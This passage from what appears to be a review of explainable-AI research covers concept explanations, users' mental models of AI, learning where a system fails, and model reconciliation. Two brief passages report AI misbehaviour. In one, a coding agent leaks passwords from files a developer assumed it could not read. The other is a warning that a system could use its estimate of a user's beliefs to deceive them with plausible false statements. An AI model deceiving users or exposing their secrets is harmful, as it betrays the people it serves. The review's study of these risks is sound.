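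However, everyone used the plain AI first, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from having seen the images before. The researchers argue that dermatologists are poor at recognising medical images they have already seen, but this doesn't rule out practice with the task. A better design would have given half the dermatologists the explanations first. There was also no round without AI, so the experiment can't show how much the AI itself helped.

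The improvement may also have come partly from greater agreement with the AI, the problem that Schoeffer and colleagues describe. In the 753 cases analysed for eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the plain AI 109 times and with the explained AI 95 times. The preprint doesn't separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

The eye-tracking results suggest that dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed. With explanations, their gaze paused an average of 22.7 times on these cases and 16.7 times on the others. But it also paused more often on disagreements without explanations (19.6 times against 14.2), so the explanations may not have been the cause.

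The reasons may not have been faithful either. The newer system predicts the diagnosis and the signs with separate parts of its output layer, so it can diagnose melanoma without relying on the sign it displays. A strict concept bottleneck would prevent that, though it could still leak hidden information.

Furby and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor judged ten images of melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The AI was right on seven of them. All the doctors could see and edit the concepts, and half of them also had heatmaps. The group with heatmaps was right 81.7% of the time and the other group 75.0%, but with only six doctors in each group, the difference was not significant.

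The doctors averaged 78.3%, better than the AI's 70%. But the study had no comparison groups that worked without AI, with only the AI's label, or with concepts they could not edit, so the doctors might have reached 78% without any help.

Doctors agreed with the AI's original answer 65.6% of the time on images where they edited a concept, compared with 81.8% on the others. Furby and colleagues think editing helped doctors judge how far to trust the AI, because 65.6% is closer to the AI's true accuracy. The agreement rate alone doesn't show this, because doctors could agree with the AI at the right rate while rejecting some of its correct answers and accepting some of its incorrect ones. Doctors may also have edited concepts mainly when they already doubted the AI.

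### Concepts shown as sets of pictures

Readers can check a named concept such as "white throat" directly. Other systems show several pictures that activate the model in a similar way, and readers have to work out what they have in common. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether people can tell a concept that generalises sensibly from one that misrepresents the scene. Thirty-three participants saw images of people near railway tracks and a simulated AI's judgement of whether each situation was dangerous. Each judgement was explained with five pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had seen. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. The table gives examples for an image of a person walking on the tracks, with ratings averaged over all scenes.

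| What the five pictures show | Type of concept | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | Precise | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on tracks | Generalising | 54.8 |
| People standing on tracks | Wrong action | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | Wrong relation to the tracks | 39.9 |
| People in blue jeans | Irrelevant | 31.9 |

Participants gave about equal ratings to a model that grouped together everyone on the tracks and a model that consistently mistook walkers for people standing still. The first may have learned something useful, because a person on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing, but the second had made a mistake. Participants were much better at noticing when the pictures did not account for where people were in relation to the tracks.

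Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, the AI's average rating was 44.3 even with irrelevant pictures. When they thought the AI had wrongly called a scene dangerous, its average rating was only 40.7 even with pictures that matched perfectly.

It is debatable whether an AI should ignore what a person near the tracks is doing, so *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) added a clearly irrelevant feature, the background of the scene. If all five pictures share the original background, the AI may be relying on the location and could fail elsewhere. An instruction video warned the 59 participants that too much similarity raises this question. They still rated the AI 55.0 on average when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. Forty participants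 had no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred variety.

People are therefore likely to notice when an important feature is missing from the pictures, but may not object when an irrelevant one is always there. For example, if every X-ray in an explanation had the same hospital's metal marker in the corner, a doctor might take the resemblance as a sign that the AI was working well. Müller and Klausing cite earlier experiments in which concept explanations helped people detect this kind of flaw, but those explanations usually isolated the irrelevant feature in a small patch of the image. Naming the feature should also make it easier to notice. Neither railway study tested this, and both measured people's opinions of the AI instead of the accuracy of their own decisions.

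### How many concepts people can use

Early methods often explained a model with hundreds or thousands of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in human studies that explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. They also found that many concepts were harder for a model to learn than the answers they were meant to explain, and argued that developers should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

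Later researchers designed their displays with this limit in mind. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts. Furby and colleagues had 22 concepts for skin conditions and put them in a scrolling list so that users saw only some at first. A doctor with a few minutes for each case would probably want far fewer than the limit of 32.

A short list of concepts can reduce accuracy or encourage leakage. The model can instead use a long list and show only the concepts that matter most for the case, as XpertXAI does with its top two. The reader then sees a manageable explanation but can't check everything behind the answer.

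### Why the results cannot isolate co-design

Four of the tasks allow a comparison between AI advice with concepts that people could not edit and similar advice without concepts. In all four (emails, sparrows, Blackjack and moles), people were two to six percentage points more accurate with concepts. The difference was statistically significant only for Blackjack and moles, and both results have the weaknesses described above. This is modest support for showing concepts. There is much less evidence that concepts help people catch wrong advice, because only the email task showed a significant improvement on cases the AI got wrong.

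None of these experiments compared an expert's concepts with a developer's, since everyone who saw concepts within a given task saw the same kind. Bogani and colleagues selected their concepts from existing datasets and reworded some for clarity. Furby and colleagues wrote the Blackjack concepts themselves and used skin concepts that two dermatologists had selected for an earlier dataset. Müller assembled the railway pictures by hand.

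Comparing results between studies doesn't isolate the effect of who chose the concepts. The melanoma experiments used dermatologists' criteria and the sparrow experiment used concepts picked by researchers, but they also differed in the readers' expertise, the AI's accuracy and the screen design. Even the improvement in the eye-tracking study may have had little to do with the dermatologists' terms, because the explanations also outlined part of the image, and an outline without words might have helped just as much.

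## Users' mental models of an AI system

The experiments on concepts varied what people saw on the screen. But whether a person follows a system's advice also depends on their mental model, which includes what they already believe about the system. For example, a doctor who thinks an X-ray model tends to miss pneumonia behind the heart will look there even when the model reports nothing.

### What a mental model is

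*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "mental model" to cognitive psychology and a 1983 book by Philip Johnson-Laird. He argued that people often reason by imagining a situation and inspecting it, instead of applying rules of logic. For example, when told that a fork is left of a plate and the plate is left of a cup, most people picture the table and see that the fork is left of the cup.

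Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied the design of everyday objects, applied the idea of mental models to machines. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) cites him for the claim that people form a mental model of any system they interact with. The model may be wrong. For example, some people turn a thermostat to its maximum to warm a cold room faster, as if opening a tap further. Most thermostats keep the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, so the room warms no faster.

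A mental model is different from trust. Two doctors may both expect an AI system that reads X-rays to be right 80% of the time, but only one of them may know that most of its errors are on blurred films. That doctor can be careful with blurred films and accept the system's advice on clear ones, while the other has to be equally wary of its advice on every film.

A user's knowledge of the task is separate from their mental model of the AI. A radiologist may be excellent at recognising pneumonia and know nothing about when the AI misses it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, distinguish mental models from "user models", which are a computer's representations of a person. For instance, a tutoring program might record which kinds of fractions a pupil can add and use this to choose the next exercise.

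Sanchez and colleagues complain that many researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory". *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 experiments and other empirical studies, found that some studies tested people's understanding of a particular system, while others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems. Someone's general theory of chatbots may be a poor indicator of whether they can predict how the one they use at work will behave.

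### Inner workings, behaviour and failures

A structural mental model covers how a system works inside, and a functional one covers what it does and how to use it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from research by Kulesza and colleagues on recommendation systems. Bansal and colleagues are interested instead in users' knowledge of where the system fails.

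People can be right about how an AI system works and wrong about when it fails, or the reverse. A hospital's IT manager may know how an X-ray model turns an image into a probability, but not that it often misses pneumonia in patients who were lying down. A nurse may wrongly think that the model compares each film with textbook pictures, but may have noticed these misses and know to ask a doctor to look again. The nurse's mental model is less accurate about how the software works but more useful for catching its errors.

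Sanchez and colleagues give an example from programming. Developers use a .gitignore file to list files that their version-control software should ignore. A developer who understands this may still wrongly assume that an AI coding agent can't read those files. If the files contain passwords, the agent may send the passwords to an outside company.

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, describe three ways a mental model can differ from the system. It can lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or connect relevant things incorrectly. They imagine an AI that diagnoses diabetes and considers the time of the request, because meals affect blood glucose. A user who doesn't know this will sometimes be surprised by its answers. Another user may assume that the AI interprets blood glucose differently in people who already have diabetes, although its training data included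 too few such people for it to learn this.

Rismani and colleagues tested whether knowing more about how a system works helps people catch its errors. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions. Whenever participants asked for help, the assistant offered up to five continuations, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

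The group with the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. In a pilot with eight people, by contrast, 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group contained errors, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main experiment, two-thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, against 42% of those who saw the long one. This difference was not statistically significant, but it could account for some of the long-video group's extra grammar mistakes. Still, the result makes sense if knowing how a system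 works is separate from knowing how it fails, because the long video explained how the assistant produced suggestions but did not cover the planted mistakes.

### How researchers measure mental models

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, draw, predict or do.

In an interview, people describe how they think the system works. In a think-aloud study, they say what they are thinking while they use it. Hoffman and colleagues note that these methods give rich information, but it takes a long time to analyse, and that interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. People often overestimate how well they understand a complex system, and some of what they know is hard to put into words. Explaining something also helps people learn it, so an interview can improve the mental model it is supposed to measure.

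Participants can also draw the system's parts and the connections between them, and researchers then compare the drawing with an expert's account. Hoffman and colleagues break down an explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six statements, one of which is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. The share of these that appear in a user's account roughly measures how complete the account is. However, the score weights essential and trivial parts equally. Many neural networks also have no simple expert diagram to compare a user's drawing with.

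Schrills and Franke propose a method for testing users' mental models of an AI system. The researcher builds a mock AI with known rules and shows participants some patients along with the AI's diagnoses. Participants then use lists of options to assemble the rules they think the AI follows, such as "if blood glucose is high and the patient is tired, diabetes becomes more likely". The researcher can count the missing parts, irrelevant parts and wrong connections. This shows exactly where a participant's mental model is wrong, but the method only works for systems simple enough to run on such rules.

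A quicker method is to have people predict the system's next output. Schrills and Franke object that a count of correct predictions doesn't show which belief caused the wrong ones. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend following the predictions with interviews.

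Another problem is that when a system is usually right, someone who knows the right answers can often predict its output without knowing anything about the system. If an X-ray model is right on 80 of 100 films, a radiologist who reads every film correctly and predicts that the model will agree will be right about its output 80% of the time.

Predicting errors is closer to what users need to do, but it also requires careful scoring. Someone who always predicts that the AI will be right scores 80% on the same 100 films. A user who foresees 12 of its 20 errors but wrongly doubts 8 of its 80 right answers scores 84% (12 + 72), only slightly more. Researchers should therefore report the share of errors foreseen (here 60%) separately from the share of right answers doubted (10%). They should also collect the predictions before showing the AI's answers, because otherwise a good doctor can spot a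 wrong diagnosis through medical knowledge alone. Even then, the predictions won't show why the user expects an error, or whether they would expect one in an unfamiliar kind of case.

Researchers sometimes infer people's mental models from their performance with the system. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that the moves people make in a game can reveal their mental models as well as their conscious answers do. But Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated factory process well while understanding it poorly or wrongly. They also cite one in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. They recommend using more than one method, and suggest that 10 to 12 participants may be enough for slow methods.

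### Explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues did some of the best-known early work on explaining AI systems to users. In a 2012 experiment, they taught people how a music recommender worked. According to Rismani and colleagues' summary, this helped people build more accurate mental models and made them more satisfied with the recommendations.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza and colleagues asked what an explanation of an AI system should contain. They distinguished soundness, how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, from completeness, how much of the system it describes. If a music recommender compares listeners with similar taste and also considers a song's tempo, "It finds people with similar taste" is sound but incomplete, while "It plays whatever is most popular" is unsound.

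In one study, users of a music recommender received explanations that differed in soundness and completeness. Completeness seemed to matter more for the accuracy of their mental models. Very unsound explanations took more mental effort and reduced users' trust. These findings are evidence against the very short, simplified explanations that many commercial systems give, at least when users have time to read more. They don't establish how much a doctor should read about each X-ray, because a listener can skip a bad song in a second, and understanding how a recommender works doesn't necessarily tell users when to overrule it.

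### Learning where an AI fails

Bansal and colleagues studied that second kind of knowledge. They define an error boundary as a function that gives, for each case, whether the AI's answer is correct:

f(x, h(x)) = true or false,

where *x* is the case and *h(x)* is the AI's answer. The user's mental model is a similar function, m(x′), which gives the cases that the user expects the AI to get right. The user's version has x′ because a person may have different information from the AI. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking their tablets, for instance, while the AI has test results that the doctor hasn't seen.

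To study how people learn an error boundary, the researchers paid online workers to play a game. Objects moved along a production line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer or click "compute" to get the right one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for clicking "compute". They saw the result after each choice.

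The researchers had decided at random what counted as a defect, so nobody could judge the objects for themselves. The only way to earn much was to learn when Marvin failed. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average

4p − 16(1 − p) cents,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8.

On average, workers got closer to the best possible strategy as they played. In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about the blue ones, the worker made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came in about the first 45 rounds.

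Bansal and colleagues compared error boundaries of different complexity, with 25 workers in each condition. People earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also generally earned less when the objects had more features. This is expected because each extra feature adds possible explanations for each error, and people have to remember enough past cases to rule them out.

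However, lengthening a rule by adding a condition to a single combination increased earnings when the number of features was held constant, because the errors became more specific. For example, a rule about "small red squares" covers fewer objects than a rule about "squares", so users have fewer objects to worry about.

Less consistent errors made it harder for workers to learn when to trust Marvin. In some versions, Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule but was always right about the others, and workers still improved over time. But when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. Workers could easily mistake an error on an object that didn't fit the rule for evidence of a different rule.

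The payments may also have contributed to this result. When Marvin was right about 85% of the objects that didn't fit the rule, accepting its answer on one of them paid an average of 1 cent (4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15). In the other versions, it paid 4 cents every time. Workers therefore had much less to gain by learning when to trust Marvin.

The researchers conclude that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are simpler and more consistent. The experiment supports this principle, but probably makes learning look easier than it would be at work. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but this may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn. Workers also immediately found out whether Marvin had been right, whereas a doctor may not learn about a missed tumour for months.

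Developers could instead tell users about the errors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling them how the AI performs on particular groups of cases. A doctor could then read that the model does badly on blurred films, rather than discovering it through mistakes that harm patients. Developers can describe only the failures they have found.

### Why a more accurate update can make a team worse

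People learn the error boundary of the version they have used, and an update may move it. Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can reduce the combined accuracy of the person and the AI.

In a hypothetical example, an X-ray model is right about all 80 of the younger patients in a group of 100 and wrong about all 20 of the older ones. A doctor who has learned this accepts the model's advice on the younger patients and reads the older patients' films herself, getting 18 of them right. Together, the doctor and the model are right about 98 patients.

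The developers then release a version that is right about all the older patients but wrong about 10 of the younger ones, which raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The doctor doesn't know that the pattern of errors has changed and carries on as before. She accepts the 10 new errors and still gets two of the older patients wrong, so the team is right about only 88 patients, two fewer than the new model alone.

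Bansal and colleagues call an update backward compatible if the new model is still right where the old one was. They measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that stay correct, which here is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. If the developers had instead fixed 10 of the errors on older patients and introduced none on younger ones, the new model would also have been 90% accurate, and the doctor's old habits would still have produced 98 right answers. Developers can encourage compatibility during training by penalising new errors on cases that the old model got right.

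The damage need not be permanent, because the doctor can learn the new boundary. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* cites a study of a word-guessing game in which people tended to revise their mental models when the AI did something unexpected. In a hospital, though, some of those surprises would be missed diagnoses. Telling doctors which cases the update has changed would be safer.

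### Errors that do not follow human difficulty

Language models are much harder to learn about than Marvin. Users can type almost anything, so they have no short list of features to connect with the errors, and the same request may produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Many people instead rely on what they know about other people, and expect a model that can do a hard task to manage an easy one.

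*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the "jagged frontier" of AI, in which systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. Language models have summarised vast amounts of text and used dozens of languages, yet miscounted the letters in common words. Newer models may no longer make those mistakes, but users then have to learn what mistakes the new models make. The paper also cites evidence that people who see how an AI performs on one task often can't predict how it will do on another.

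The problem extends to voice assistants and chatbots generally. In their systematic review, *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, Cena and Grasso (2025) attribute many unsatisfactory interactions to a gap between what people expect and what they experience.

Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

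Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. The computer picked a random price for each diagram, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. They received 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly. This gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them, because a lower bid can't reduce the price and may make them miss a chance worth more than its price.

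| Errors participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $0.27 |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 |
| On easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| On hard diagrams | $0.25 |

As expected, participants bid less when the AI made more errors. Whether those errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no statistically significant difference to bids. Earlier studies had found that people judged a system less accurate when it failed at tasks described as easy. Participants here also lowered their expectations of AI slightly more after errors on easy diagrams, but this had no clear effect on their bids.

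People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI were an exception. Those of them who saw five errors bid significantly less when the errors were on easy diagrams. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. Perhaps people who follow AI already expect it to make odd mistakes.

After seeing one error in ten, people bid 27 cents, far less than the 45 cents that a 90% chance of winning 50 cents should be worth to someone sure of those odds. This gap does not show whether they relied on the tool too little, because they had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

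The averages also can't show whether participants learned the error boundary. A person who had noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. Comparing the bids for each kind of diagram would be a better test of participants' mental models.

Anthis and colleagues offer an explanation for the lack of a clear difference. They distinguish alignment (whether a system's abilities match what people expect) from clarity (how sure people are about what it can do). A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but its behavior is easy to predict. In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams may have been surprising, but their pattern was about as easy to notice as the pattern of errors on hard ones.

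If this is right, people can cope with an AI that fails in strange cases as long as those cases are easy to recognise. The researchers propose testing this with errors that occur at random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that such errors would be much harder to learn. There is little other evidence because few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors (*Navigating AI Errors*, 2026).

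## How a mental model changes what an explanation communicates

People learn different things from the same explanation, depending on what they think it is evidence of. For example, an AI system might report pneumonia on a chest X-ray and show a heatmap with a red patch over the lower right lung. A junior doctor may think the patch shows where the disease is. A radiologist who has used heatmaps before may think it shows only that this part of the image influenced the model, and examine that area to find out why. A manager watching a demonstration may hardly notice where the patch is, and conclude that the software must be competent because it can show its reasons.

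If the model had reacted to the edge of a rib, the radiologist would have a good chance of discovering this, because she checks what is under the patch. The junior doctor might find a faint shadow there and mistake it for the disease. The manager would be just as impressed by a patch over the other lung. Only the radiologist interprets the heatmap as intended, and even she has to assume that it faithfully shows what the model reacted to.

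Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. But an explanation that fits well can also hide an error in the advice.

### How much an explanation should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far an explanation should raise or lower a reader's confidence in the advice. It is simplest to state in odds. If an AI is right four times for every time it is wrong, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1, or 80%. When the reader sees good reasons for an answer,

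new odds = old odds × (share of right answers with good reasons) / (share of wrong answers with good reasons).

In a hypothetical example, a doctor puts the odds that an X-ray model's answer is right at 4 to 1. She thinks the model gives good reasons for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When she sees good reasons, she multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3 and gets 12 to 1, or about 92%. But if the model actually gives good reasons for 90% of its wrong answers too, the multiplier is 1 and the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

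The table shows what her mistake means for 100 X-rays.

| | What the doctor expects | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, AI right | 72 | 72 |
| Good reasons, AI wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Poor reasons, AI right | 8 | 8 |
| Poor reasons, AI wrong | 14 | 2 |

The AI is right 80% of the time whether its reasons look good or poor, but the user believes that an answer is more likely to be right when the reasons look good. When they do, she expects one answer in 13 to be wrong, but one in five is, so she over-relies on the AI. When the reasons look poor, she thinks the AI has only a 36% chance of being right (8 out of 22), so she under-relies on it.

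Few doctors would do this calculation, but it gives a standard for judging how they respond. It also suggests that developers could ask doctors to rate the explanations for a set of test cases without knowing which answers were right, then publish the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers whose explanations were rated good. If the two shares were equal, users should not trust an answer more because its explanation sounds good.

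A doctor can get better evidence by checking an explanation than by relying on how good the system's explanations generally are. If the system reports consolidation and she then finds it on the film, she has learned something about the patient. But if she had seen it beforehand, her original odds should already include it, and she shouldn't count it again.

### Model reconciliation

Researchers in AI planning, the study of how machines choose sequences of actions, have built methods that take the user's beliefs into account. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats explanation as a form of model reconciliation. The system estimates the user's mental model of it, compares this with the model it actually uses, and supplies the smallest correction needed for its behaviour to make sense to the user.

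For example, imagine a robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The main lift takes two minutes, the service lift four and the ramp seven. A nurse sees the robot take the ramp and wonders why. The robot's model of the hospital contains three facts that she doesn't know:

- The main lift is out of order.
- Only patients may use the service lift before noon.
- The pharmacy now closes at six instead of five.

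The system adds each of these facts separately to its estimate of the nurse's model and works out which route she would expect. If she knew only that the main lift was out of order, she would expect the robot to take the service lift. If she knew only about the service lift, she would expect it to take the main lift. The pharmacy's closing time alone would not change the route she expects. The system then tries pairs of facts and finds that the first two together make the ramp the quickest route, so its explanation mentions both lifts and leaves out the pharmacy.

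Another nurse may already know that the main lift is out of order, so she needs to hear only about the service lift. Either nurse can also use the explanation to find a mistake. If engineers repaired the main lift an hour ago, a nurse who knows this can tell that the robot's information is out of date. But she can't check facts that the explanation omits, so she couldn't tell from it if the robot had the wrong closing time for the pharmacy.

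The same approach could help with AI decision support. A doctor may be surprised when a system reports pneumonia on an almost clear film, because she thinks it uses only the image. If it also uses blood tests, a line about the patient's high white-cell count may be all the explanation she needs. Unlike most planning systems, however, a neural network has no explicit list of facts and actions to compare with the user's beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues note that many modern systems form internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. Developers would need something like a list of concepts before they could compare the system's model with the user's.

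They would also need to estimate what the user believes. They could interview or test users, or draw on professional guidelines and past decisions made without AI. They could also start from a standard profile of, say, a newly qualified doctor, which the system would update with what each user has already read. A wrong estimate can make the explanation useless. For instance, if the system wrongly assumed that the first nurse knew about the main lift, it would mention only the service lift and leave her as puzzled as before.

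Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a system could use its estimate of a person's beliefs to deceive that person. A false statement can also make the system's behaviour seem sensible, and the system can use the estimate to choose a statement the person is unlikely to question.

### Data scientists and their own tools

To read an explanation correctly, a person also needs to know what the display shows. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with data scientists, who should be better prepared than most users. They gave 11 of them US census records, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two explanation tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, so a reader can see each one as a graph.

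The researchers had altered the data to include common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the higher earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38. They then asked the data scientists questions that gave them a chance to notice each problem.

| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
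| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Two features for the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Records from 1994 possibly out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Difficulty of improving the model from a few errors | 8 of 11 |

Almost everyone recognised that the data might be out of date, but they could have worked that out without a graph. They did much worse on the problems with ages and employers, where they had to look closely at the data or the display. All 11 used one of the tools, so we can't tell from the counts whether they would have found more problems without one.

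Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the graphs showed, even after a standard tutorial. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. They did so even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense, though this was less common among more experienced data scientists. Some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and produced graphs. Like the manager at the demonstration, they took the existence of an explanation as evidence of quality.

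### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step account of how each one worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower.

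Martens and colleagues warn that AI explanations can create a similar illusion, in which users believe they understand the logic of a model that is too complex for them to follow. For example, a SHAP chart may show that a patient's age raised a prediction. A reader may feel that this explains the prediction without being able to say how it would change if the patient were ten years younger. The data scientists who could not describe their graphs may have had this illusion, but Kaur and colleagues' results could also mean that they knew they didn't understand the graphs and trusted the tools anyway.

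Asking users to predict the model's answer to a slightly different case could show them the gap in their understanding before they rely on the system.

### Readers with and without AI training

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and needed a robot to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions but commented on them differently:

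- One gave reasons in words, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One simply named each action, for example "I will stand still".
- One displayed numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was.

The numbers had no labels, so participants couldn't tell what they measured or which action each one referred to. Yet the AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that named its actions. The online workers didn't clearly rank any robot as more intelligent than another. On the other four questions, including how understandable the robots were and how confident participants felt in them, they preferred the robot that named its actions to the one with numbers.

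Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, but for different reasons. Some students saw the numbers as signs of a calculation and thought they would be useful if something went wrong. Some online workers were impressed because the numbers were obscure. Marcel Lahaye's lecture slides on the experiment quote one worker who judged the robot intelligent "because I could not understand" its output.

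The numbers had no usable meaning for either group, so participants must have supplied these interpretations themselves. But the study measured impressions, not decisions. The students also probably differed from the online workers in more than their knowledge of AI, although the groups were similar in age and education.

Professional training can also change how people read an accuracy score. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which business analysts read the score as showing whether a system was good or bad overall, while data scientists considered what kinds of error lay behind it. A hospital manager and a data scientist could therefore both understand "90% accurate" correctly but have different questions about missed diseases.

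### Clinicians shown explanations that disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units what they thought of this. The clinicians looked at a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, they saw the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two methods.

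The AI correctly predicted that both patients would deteriorate. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision, and six said accurate predictions mattered more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Twelve of the 14 saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient alongside other information.

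This is a sensible way to read an explanation if clinicians only need to decide whether to see the patient. These clinicians gave the explanation little weight as evidence that the alert was right. But the disagreement between methods could matter if they used the explanation to decide what to check first. A nurse who looked for a breathing problem because one method listed respiratory rate might lose time if the patient's blood pressure was falling.

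The study can't show how clinicians would respond to disagreement over a false alarm, because both predictions were correct. It also relied on what people said in interviews. Twelve participants said they trusted a system more when its output matched their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred a method because it fitted "my ground truth". That would make an explanation least persuasive when the AI had detected something the doctor had missed.

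Rahman and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians mainly want explanations when the AI's output differs from what they expected. Common types of explanation may not help much in those cases. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) reports a text classification experiment comparing factual explanations, which give the reasons for an output, with counterfactual ones. Factual explanations seemed appropriate when the output matched users' expectations, but neither type seemed appropriate when the output surprised them.

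### Explanations that anticipate a misconception

People surprised by an answer often want to know why it is better than the one they had in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the two. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested a system that predicts the user's answer and explains why the AI's suggestion is better.

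Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the option of doing it indoors. The contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates is better for flexibility.

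The system produced this comparison in four steps:

1. A task model scored the exercises on their intensity, goals and fit with the person's preferences, using weights learned from an exercise expert's choices.
2. A human model scored them in the same way, but with weights learned from the choices of online workers who had no AI. Its highest-scoring exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, became the predicted human answer.
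3. The system compared the two exercises using the expert's weights and kept only the points on which they differed.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turned these points into prose and filled in basic facts, such as that pilates improves flexibility.

This is similar to model reconciliation because it uses an estimate of what the user believes to decide what to leave out. But it tries to correct a belief about exercise, so someone could learn that pilates improves flexibility and still know nothing about when the AI fails.

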